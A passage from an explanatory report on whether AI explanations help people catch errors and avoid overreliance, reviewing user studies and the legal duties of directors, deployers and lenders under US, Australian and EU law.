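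Perhaps the most useful finding for designers is that people rarely edited the tree unless Hippo asked them something. With plain text, only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions. The chief executive who has heard about the partner firm might therefore read past an editable line about the $100 margin, but mention the partner if the system asked whether anything could change the contract. The system would have to ask the right questions. A neuroscientist who tried Hippo for research saw it stop where there was nothing to add, and another participant thought that a model which kept asking for confirmation couldn't be very good.

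The closest example to an organisational decision was a follow-up session with a financial analyst who was evaluating the acquisition of a company. In response to Hippo's prompts, the analyst supplied information about the target's market share and technology, and Hippo used it in later branches. The analyst liked being able to anticipate executives' questions. This was one early-stage session with someone who had asked to use the tool, and Pang and colleagues don't report what happened to the acquisition.

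### Whether readers catch more mistakes

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well people detect errors. They had 125 university students check ten worked solutions to school maths problems, and nine of the solutions contained a planted error. Each student used one of four formats: plain text (the baseline), one highlighted step at a time, a short program that the student could run line by line, or a graph that linked each number to the calculation it came from.

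| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students using any of the three interactive formats were more accurate on both measures than those reading plain text, but the differences in time could be due to chance. The middle column is the stronger evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group did, but would still have had to guess where each error was.

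The results don't show which feature helped, because the interactive formats also included a summary of the problem and colour-coded numbers. No format was clearly better for a particular type of error. The type closest to an unstated assumption was a missing step, but each student saw only one example of it, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The paper also reports identical overall test results for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with plain text don't have this problem.

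A later experiment with problems from the same collection had a less encouraging result. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided an AI's solutions into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal and labelled premises. Readers could click to see which earlier steps each one used. If they corrected a step, the model redid the rest. Eighty people judged four solutions each, two right and two wrong, either in this format or as plain text.

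People rated the labelled steps as easier to use and more useful. But those with labelled steps judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those with plain text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 people with labelled steps ever recognised a wrong solution as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain text. Among those who did, the corrections worked 36% of the time with labelled steps and 60% with plain text, a difference that could also be due to chance.

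The labelled solutions were about three times as long as the plain ones, which may have cancelled out any benefit of the structure. The errors also differed, because Schröppel used the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot than planted ones. Only half the solutions were wrong, so readers gained less from being suspicious. This matters to leaders because labelling the premises made people feel better able to check the reasoning without making them measurably better at it.

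*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between what people felt and what they caught. The ReTrace system uses a second model to sort a reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem, reaching a first solution and checking it. Readers see a summary of each phase and can open it to read the original text. Eighteen people used the raw trace and two visual versions (nested blocks and a timeline). They worked on an arithmetic problem, a logic puzzle and a question about a medieval war.

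People tended to write better summaries of the model's strategy with the visual versions. The nested blocks also made the task feel like less effort, and all but one person preferred a visual version to the raw trace. But 17 of the 18 people correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right from the raw trace, compared with 17 from the blocks and 16 from the timeline. The questions, such as how many hair clips someone sold in total over two months, were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement.

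ReTrace might help an analyst navigate a long trace, and several participants were surprised by how much of the reasoning was repeated checking. But ReTrace sorts the text by what the model was doing, so an assumption about customers could be in any phase, and a reader who stops at the summaries may never see it.

All three experiments used tasks, mostly school maths, that readers could check using only what was on the page. For the launch, leaders can't learn what is in the cancellation records from the AI's reasoning, however it is arranged.

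### Linking each claim to its evidence

Links to the sources may be more useful to readers who need evidence from outside the reasoning. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides both an AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims. It shows which claims in the answer have support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. If an AI's summary of the launch survey were checked this way, the omitted claims might include the fact that only existing customers had answered.

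Twenty-six NASA researchers tested PaperTrail against a version with ordinary source links. They edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one comparing four papers and the other defending one paper against criticism. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − number of word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version

A score of 1 means that someone left the draft as it was, apart from trivial changes.

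| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail and found the tool harder to use, but they didn't edit the drafts more, and their confidence hardly changed. With ordinary links, people who trusted the AI more tended to leave more of its text alone. That connection disappeared with PaperTrail, so even people who had become more sceptical didn't edit more.

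Lack of time is a likely reason. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half the participants complained of time pressure. One said the deadline made them rely on the AI more and check less. A chief executive with 20 minutes to consider a recommendation is in much the same position. If a display makes her doubt a claim but she has no time to follow it up, she may approve the recommendation anyway. An analyst could make better use of the same display a few days earlier, while there is still time to open the records.

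However, the reliance score can't distinguish careful readers from careless ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so a researcher who checked every claim and found nothing to fix would get the same score as one who checked nothing.

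## Which managers question an explanation and which defer to it

A good explanation makes no difference if its reader skips it, can't judge it or would rather not know what it contains. Most experiments report how an explanation's format affected the average reader, so they are little help in predicting how a particular executive will read the case for a $10 million launch.

### What an average over many studies can hide

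Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The people in these studies had to choose between fixed answers. Some had an AI's prediction with an explanation, while others had the prediction alone or no help at all. Haag measured the benefit of explanations like this:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) ÷ standard deviation

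Explained predictions improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations (the typical spread in accuracy between people) compared with no help, based on 4,589 participants. The improvement over AI advice alone was only 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a typical person who saw explanations would do better than about 54% of the people who saw only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit.

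Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but in those with a low risk it was only 0.05, which could easily be chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation didn't account for the differences between studies. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these gaps could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the formats work equally well, because the plausible range for counterfactuals is wide (−0.26 to 0.21) and a format that helps with one task may hinder another. In Haag's examples, explanations of why a model gave its answer helped people classify medical images but sometimes led to worse decisions in an investment task. The analysis also didn't compare assumption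 lists, argument maps or reasoning traces.

An average can also hide differences between managers. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points among managers who know the market and lowers it by 8 points among those who don't. If the two groups are the same size, the average gain is one point. A company that saw only this average would wrongly conclude that the explanation hardly affects either group.

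### Experienced managers and managers with doctorates

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, reports a trial that looked for differences of this kind. The paper describes Aristotle, an AI system that helps managers set out a strategy as a causal theory, meaning a chain of causes and effects that would make the business succeed. For example, better forecasts might stop a restaurant from ordering too much food, which would cut waste and raise its margins.

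In December 2024, 976 managers in the United States and Britain each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it. They then revised the plan alone, with plain GPT-4o, or with a reduced version of Aristotle. The reduced version sorted each message into a request for a new theory or a request for guidance, and sent it to an assistant built for that job. Both AI systems used the same model and appeared under the name Aristotle, so participants couldn't tell which one they had. Two experts scored every plan before and after revision without knowing what help its author had received.

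This table shows how much more each group's ratings changed than those of similar managers who worked alone:

| Managers | Help | Own estimate of success (percentage points) | Confidence (1 to 7) | Quality according to experts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | Plain GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.21 | +0.255 |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3 | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | Plain GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
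| 184 with at least ten years in management | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.39 | +0.42 |
| 113 with doctorates | Plain GPT-4o | +4.7 | +0.12 | +0.55 |
| 113 with doctorates | Aristotle | +8.4 | −0.06 | +0.16 |

Overall, managers became more confident with either system, but only plain GPT-4o clearly improved their plans. The extra confidence was probably misplaced. Before getting any help, managers gave their plans an average 63% chance of success, which is already generous for a start-up with such an ambitious goal.

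Experienced managers improved their plans with Aristotle. Their confidence also rose by 0.39 points, more than the average rise for all Aristotle users, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as free of inflated confidence. The rise may have been justified, since their plans had improved.

Managers with doctorates became much more optimistic with Aristotle, without a clear improvement in quality. The way they used it may explain why. Among them, 64% of Aristotle users sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used plain GPT-4o, and the Aristotle users more often asked the system to do the whole task. Requests to evaluate or refine an idea were equally common among experienced and highly educated Aristotle users, at 36%, so these results don't establish that experienced managers questioned the system while highly educated ones deferred to it.

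The subgroup results are also imprecise. Each comparison among experienced managers involves roughly 60 people per group, and their gain of 0.42 with Aristotle could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8. Their gain of 0.20 with plain GPT-4o has a similar margin of error, so the trial doesn't establish that experienced managers do better with Aristotle.

The full system has ten assistants, including one that draws the causal theory as a graph, one that helps the user estimate the probability of each part, and one that tests the assumptions. The trial included none of these, which is the bigger limitation for a leader who wants to see assumptions. It also used a model from August 2024, and the researchers chose an easy problem and a minimal system to make any benefit hard to detect. The disappointing average therefore applies to guided conversation with an old model. A manager who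 could see each link in the causal chain, and test the weakest one, might do better.

### Persuasive reasons to reject an idea

Managers in the Aristotle trial were asked to improve their own plans, but leaders more often judge someone else's. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people screening 48 proposals in a real competition for social ventures. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were not. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

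Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice that the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Written rationales increased this deference, but decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. People were more inclined to follow a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, though a rationale for a bad recommendation can also have both qualities.

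The findings changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that in the latest version, the recommendation improved decisions only when it came without a rationale. So it is unclear whether explained advice was better than no advice. In both versions, adding a rationale to the advice increased compliance but did not improve decisions. The hiring experiment with 752 people had roughly the same result.

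Wright also reports that screeners who saw rationales rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they advanced fewer ideas that the panel would have rejected. The rationales therefore seem to have made people stricter. That may suit a $10 million launch better than early screening, where a company can drop a weak idea later but may never again see a good one it rejected. The panel's judgement is also only a stand-in for success, since nobody yet knows how these ventures will turn out.

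In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues found that AI rationales influenced people's subjective judgements at every level of expertise. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment also usually followed the agent, even though they were trained in the methods they used. Experience probably helps most when it gives the reader a specific fact to check the explanation against. The head of customer service may know exactly when customers tend to leave, but an expert in health ventures may have no such fact about whether a new idea is promising.

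### Readers who barely look

Many people don't read an explanation closely enough to question it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, through highlights in the data, a bar chart or a text. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

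They spent less than five seconds on this step in 44.8% of cases. One explanation also contained a planted instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

The participants were doing more than clicking through. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, and their quick final choices were at least as accurate as their slow ones, perhaps because the quick ones were easier. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on.

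People took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. A leader who already wants to launch is therefore likely to spend the least time on an explanation that supports launching. If the three-year assumption appears only in that explanation, she may never see it, though a sceptical colleague might.

When the AI disagreed with them, people who had used AI before were harder to mislead. This table shows how often readers of text explanations gave up their first choice:

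| Reader | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without AI experience followed the AI almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. People with experience were more selective, but they rejected good advice about half the time. Spillner and colleagues didn't test these differences formally, and some of the groups were small. Experience with AI may also mean something different now that many more people use it.

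Work pressure probably makes managers more likely to skim explanations. Lane and Boussioux (2025), in a working paper on the screening experiment, connect people's deference to the mental load of judging many proposals quickly. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft survey in which one worker admitted that they used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result. Workers who had more confidence in AI also reported less critical thinking. Checking AI's work uses up some of the time it saves, so a company that rewards only speed shouldn't expect much checking.

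### Readers who prefer not to know

Some people have time to read an explanation and choose not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI predicted which borrowers were likely to default. Participants could choose whether to see its prediction and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of it.

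About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Chan offered some participants a fixed $0.50 bonus and others $1.00 if the borrower repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. People whose bonus depended on repayment looked at the prediction more often than the others but also avoided the explanation more often, particularly when they knew that it might involve race or gender. In one version, which drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it.

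Participants paid for repayment had a reason to avoid the explanation. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were women or weren't White, participants were more likely to override the profitable recommendation. Someone who never opened it could follow the AI, keep the chance of a bonus and not have to think about discrimination. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared, so the people paid for repayment weren't just avoiding extra reading.

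Still, this motive explains only part of the avoidance. More than half of all participants skipped the explanation when they had the choice, while the bonus changed that rate by about 10 percentage points. Many of the others who skipped it may have thought it wouldn't help, or may not have cared.

A second experiment found that people can also misjudge what an explanation is worth. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

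This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could learn only from it whether the gap was the reason for the AI's label. If it was, they could now discount the label, but if the AI had another reason, the certificate didn't address it. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the logic.

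A chief executive who has heard that the partner firm is looking for a buyer could make the same mistake. She may feel that she needs the AI's explanation less because of her inside knowledge, but she needs both.

Getting people to examine an explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read people's biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than those prompted by words about the job. The gender-related words made participants suspect an error but didn't help them identify the right occupation.

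### Who feels responsible for the answer

An explanation might also make a reader feel that the decision belongs partly to the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All saw an AI's estimate, and about half also saw which features had influenced it. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

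Participants then rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed, and how far the outcome was its responsibility. The researchers used these ratings to predict how often someone had abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. A positive number means that people who found the AI clearer made this mistake more often:

−0.255 (direct link) + 0.211 (through trust in its competence) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

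Finding the AI clear was, on its own, associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who found it clear also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, both of which were associated with more mistakes. Together, these two associations outweighed the link between clarity and fewer mistakes.

This account is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the sum suggests. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they only measured feelings of trust and responsibility, and did so after the task. Someone who had followed the AI might have decided afterwards that it was responsible for the outcome. The explanations correlated only weakly with responsibility (0.10) and with switching to a wrong answer (0.105), and with 200 people both correlations could be due to chance. The study gives companies reason to watch for people shifting responsibility to the AI, but it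 doesn't establish that explanations cause this.

Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards but didn't test them in their experiment. A system could record the user's own judgement before it shows the explanation, remind her that the final decision is hers, and ask her to justify any change of mind. Asking for a justification may achieve little by itself, because most analysts in Anthropic's experiment justified their choices at least partly with arguments that the agent had given them. It would be better to ask what evidence, other than the AI's explanation, changed her mind.

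### Different remedies for different readers

An executive with little time needs a check she can finish. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. One such explanation is "The launch loses money if customers stay less than two and a half years, and nobody has opened the cancellation records." The executive can read it in seconds and ask someone to open the records.

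Designs that make managers think before they accept AI advice may help least those who defer most. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, such designs gave the most help to people who already tended to reason carefully.

Extra time does little to help someone who can't judge the assumption. The Microsoft researcher Lev Tankelevitch, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, points out that people may recognise that an AI could be wrong and still lack the expertise to correct it. An executive who has never worked with surveys could study the forecast of 40,000 customers all afternoon and still be unable to judge it. The company should send each critical assumption to someone who knows the subject, whatever that person's rank or qualifications. For the length of stay, this would be the head of customer service.

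Neither approach works on an executive who would rather not know. If her bonus depends on launching this year, she can leave a shorter explanation unopened just as easily, and she can decline to ask the expert. Making the explanation less uncomfortable, as Chan did by removing the demographic details, would remove the information the executive is avoiding. It is better to have someone with no stake in the launch read the full explanation, and to put the critical assumptions in the board paper itself, so that readers see them without having to open a separate document.

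A company also has to work out which problem it has, and asking executives may not reveal it. *Beyond Black Boxes* recommends watching what people do, such as how often they revise a decision and what information they look up. Before the vote on the launch, the chairman could ask the executive which assumption would make it fail if wrong. If she hasn't noticed the three-year assumption, she probably read too quickly. If she names it but can't judge whether it is realistic, she needs help from someone who can. If she knows about the cancellation records but has never asked to see them, the chairman should find out why and have someone else check them in the meantime.

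## What the law expects leaders to examine and explain

People often confuse three legal duties. The first is directors' duty to examine advice before relying on it. If the launch fails, shareholders could sue the directors, and a court would look at what they had read and asked before they approved it. An organisation may also have to understand an AI system before using it, and to explain a decision to the person it affects. Meeting one duty doesn't satisfy the others. For example, a bank can send a rejected borrower a clear letter explaining the decision even if its directors never read the analysis behind its lending policy.

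### Examining advice before relying on it

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Australia's corporate regulator sued the directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. Centro's annual accounts had classified about A$2 billion of debt as long-term, although it was due within a year. The directors had relied on the finance staff and the auditor, who both missed the mistake.

Justice John Middleton found that the directors had breached their duty of care. They could have others prepare the accounts, but they had to read and understand the accounts themselves and compare them with what they already knew about the company. They didn't need accounting training to notice this mistake, because they knew large debts would soon fall due. Middleton also rejected the excuse that the board papers were too long, since a board can control how much information it receives and take more time to read it.

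A director who read only an AI summary of the accounts would therefore be in a weak position. The ruling applies less directly to the launch, because Australian law makes directors personally responsible for approving the annual accounts but has no such rule for a market analysis. For other advice, section 189 of the Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if they relied on the advice in good faith and after assessing it independently. The advice must come from a suitable employee, professional adviser, fellow director or board committee.

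Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar rule. Section 141(e) of its corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. It covers only directors, so a chief executive can't use it to defend what she did as an executive.

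Neither provision mentions AI. Directors who use AI advice are safest under these rules if they rely on a person who has examined it. If an analyst signs the launch forecast, the directors are relying on an employee. But they still need reason to think that she assessed the forecast herself, and most analysts in Anthropic's experiment adopted the choices their agent favoured. An AI report in the company's files might also count as a company record, but that argument is untested, and directors would be unwise to depend on it.

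*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows how reliance can fail. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had spoken for 20 minutes, and none of the directors had read the merger agreement. The price looked generous because the shares had been trading below $40. The finance staff had calculated whether the company's cash flow could repay the debt from a buyout, but had not tried to work out what the company was worth.

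The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent, partly because they hadn't asked how Van Gorkom had arrived at the price. The court held that section 141(e) protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". The $55 was a real figure but, like the count of 40,000 people who ticked "interested", it didn't measure what the decision-makers needed to know. The directors could have learned that by asking where the figure came from.

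Directors now face less financial risk. In 1986, Delaware began letting companies adopt a clause that shields directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The case is still a useful guide to what judges expect from a board that relies on a figure someone else produced.

These rules put pressure on directors to ask about managers' assumptions, but none requires managers to disclose them to the board in any particular form. A list of the assumptions attached to the minutes, with the directors' questions and the answers they received, would be good evidence that the directors had asked.

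### Understanding a system before using it

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it in its work. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, the list includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It normally covers an AI that ranks job applicants, but it does not cover one that recommends a $10 million launch.

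For high-risk systems, the Act divides information like this:

| Provision | What it requires | Who receives the information | Does it require assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider keeps technical documentation, including the main design choices | Regulators and official assessors | Yes, with the reasons for the design choices |
| Article 13 | The provider supplies clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits | The deployer | Not by name |
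| Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it | The people who oversee it | Not by name |
| Article 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, appoints competent overseers with real authority, and keeps logs for at least six months | People about whom the system helps to make decisions learn that it is in use | No |

The technical documentation, which goes to regulators, is the only document that must state a system's design assumptions. The organisation that uses the system gets the instructions instead. Suppose a provider trains a hiring system to predict who will stay in a job for two years, on the assumption that people who stay are good employees. The technical documentation should state that assumption. The instructions must describe the system's purpose and limits, so a careful provider might state it there too, but a less careful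 one might only write that the system "identifies strong candidates".

Article 10 requires providers to address the assumption about what the data are supposed to measure, which is especially hard for a deployer to see. In the child-welfare example, the mistake was to treat recorded referrals as the risk without an investigation. A deployer that wants to see this assumption can require the provider to disclose it in the purchase contract.

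Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. This requirement is modest, because people can know about the tendency and still rely too much on the output.

An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the new date. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore doesn't yet have to meet the duties in the table.

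### Models and agents in American banks

American bank supervisors addressed assumptions long before the AI Act. Their main guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under the new guidance, a model becomes riskier as it depends on more assumptions or more critical ones, and several models can fail together if they share an assumption. A bank should normally have a model validated before first using it, which includes assessing and documenting the model's main assumptions. If the bank urgently needs to use the model before then, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations.

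The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. A junior analyst with no stake in a launch may know that customers leave after two years but lack the influence to stop the launch. The guidance adds that business managers may question a model's assumptions, particularly when its results are unexpected. They may ask fewer questions about a result they hoped for, so a bank should ask for a challenge even when the results aren't surprising.

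These assumptions appear in documents that stay inside the bank. The guidance encourages people who use a model's results to communicate its limitations, but doesn't prescribe how to present them to leaders. It also isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 would give even a bank little help with a recommendation like the launch. The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, such as the launch formula. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the agent that supplied the numbers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says generative and agentic AI are excluded because they are new and changing rapidly.

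The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers generative and agentic AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". Under it, risk depends mainly on what could happen if a system fails, not on how sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

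That example could mislead a bank about AI recommendations. An internal draft moves no money, but if a board relies on it when buying another company, an error could cost far more than a mistaken payment. A bank that follows the framework's own principle would classify the draft by the decision it supports.

Under the framework, examiners may also consider whether human overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). An executive with a one-page summary and 20 minutes has the authority but may lack the information and practical ability. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new obligations for banks, but examiners are asking related questions. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a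 Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October 2026, described American regulators asking banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person needs different information than the bank's directors do. She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether its information about her was right, and how to challenge the refusal.

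Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Under European regulators' guidelines, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result as a formality.

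In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what the right requires in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. According to CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. It argued that the rest of the information was a protected trade secret.

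The agency had to explain the score even though it was the operator that had refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what the customer should receive. He wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

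The Court of Justice focused on whether the customer could understand the explanation. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Giving her only the algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* points out that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

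For this customer, the three kinds of explanation might look like this (the details are invented):

| Explanation | What she might receive | Likely to be sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Score = 480 + 12 × years at address + 3 × age | No |
| Every step | Forty pages on how the system retrieved, converted and combined her data | No |
| Principles and a what-if | "We used your age and how long you have lived at your address. You scored 585, and the operator requires 600. We recorded one year at your address. With three years, you would have passed." | Probably |

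The last explanation lets her spot a mistake. If she has lived at the address for six years, she can send the agency proof. But she can't learn from it why the agency thinks that people who move often are less likely to pay. The ruling requires the agency to explain how it used her data, but doesn't expressly require evidence that the assumptions behind that use are sound. A regulator or a court may have to examine those assumptions.

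If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that impose a blanket denial of access when a trade secret is at stake. The right to an explanation could still change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

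Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. Someone affected by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, which they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

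For example, a company might tell a rejected job applicant that an AI ranked her 40th, mainly because of a two-year gap in her employment, and that a manager interviewed only the top 20. This explanation seems to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the company to disclose its assumption that people with gaps leave sooner, although that assumption could be why she was rejected. It is also unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect, because Article 86 depends on the same list of systems as the high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027, but is in a different chapter.

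American lenders have a narrower duty, which is to tell applicants they turn down the main reasons in an "adverse action notice". According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the risk ratings in the OCC's framework depend partly on whether a bank can trace an AI's output to a rationale good enough for such a notice. The notice goes to the applicant and covers only one decision, so a bank could do well on that factor while its directors remained unaware of the assumptions behind its lending.

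### Reasons from public agencies

American federal agencies have the broadest duty to disclose assumptions. When an agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish its reasons, and a court can strike the regulation down if those reasons don't connect the evidence to the choice. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about lead in petrol, a federal appeals court required the Environmental Protection Agency to explain the assumptions and methodology behind any predictive model it used. The explanation goes into a public record, where companies, campaigners and judges can challenge it.

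The public record can be so long that few people find the assumption that matters. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page explanation, although the law requires a "concise general statement".

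Caputo, a law professor, thinks AI could make such records easier to examine. A member of Congress could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and learn that the benefits exceed the costs only at a certain value for each life saved and a certain discount rate. The system would also show how the conclusion changes with other values. This would pass all four tests of an inspectable assumption if the reader could also check the sources. But the agency would control the system and could design it to favour the agency's own proposal, so Caputo suggests that an independent body review samples of the system's answers.

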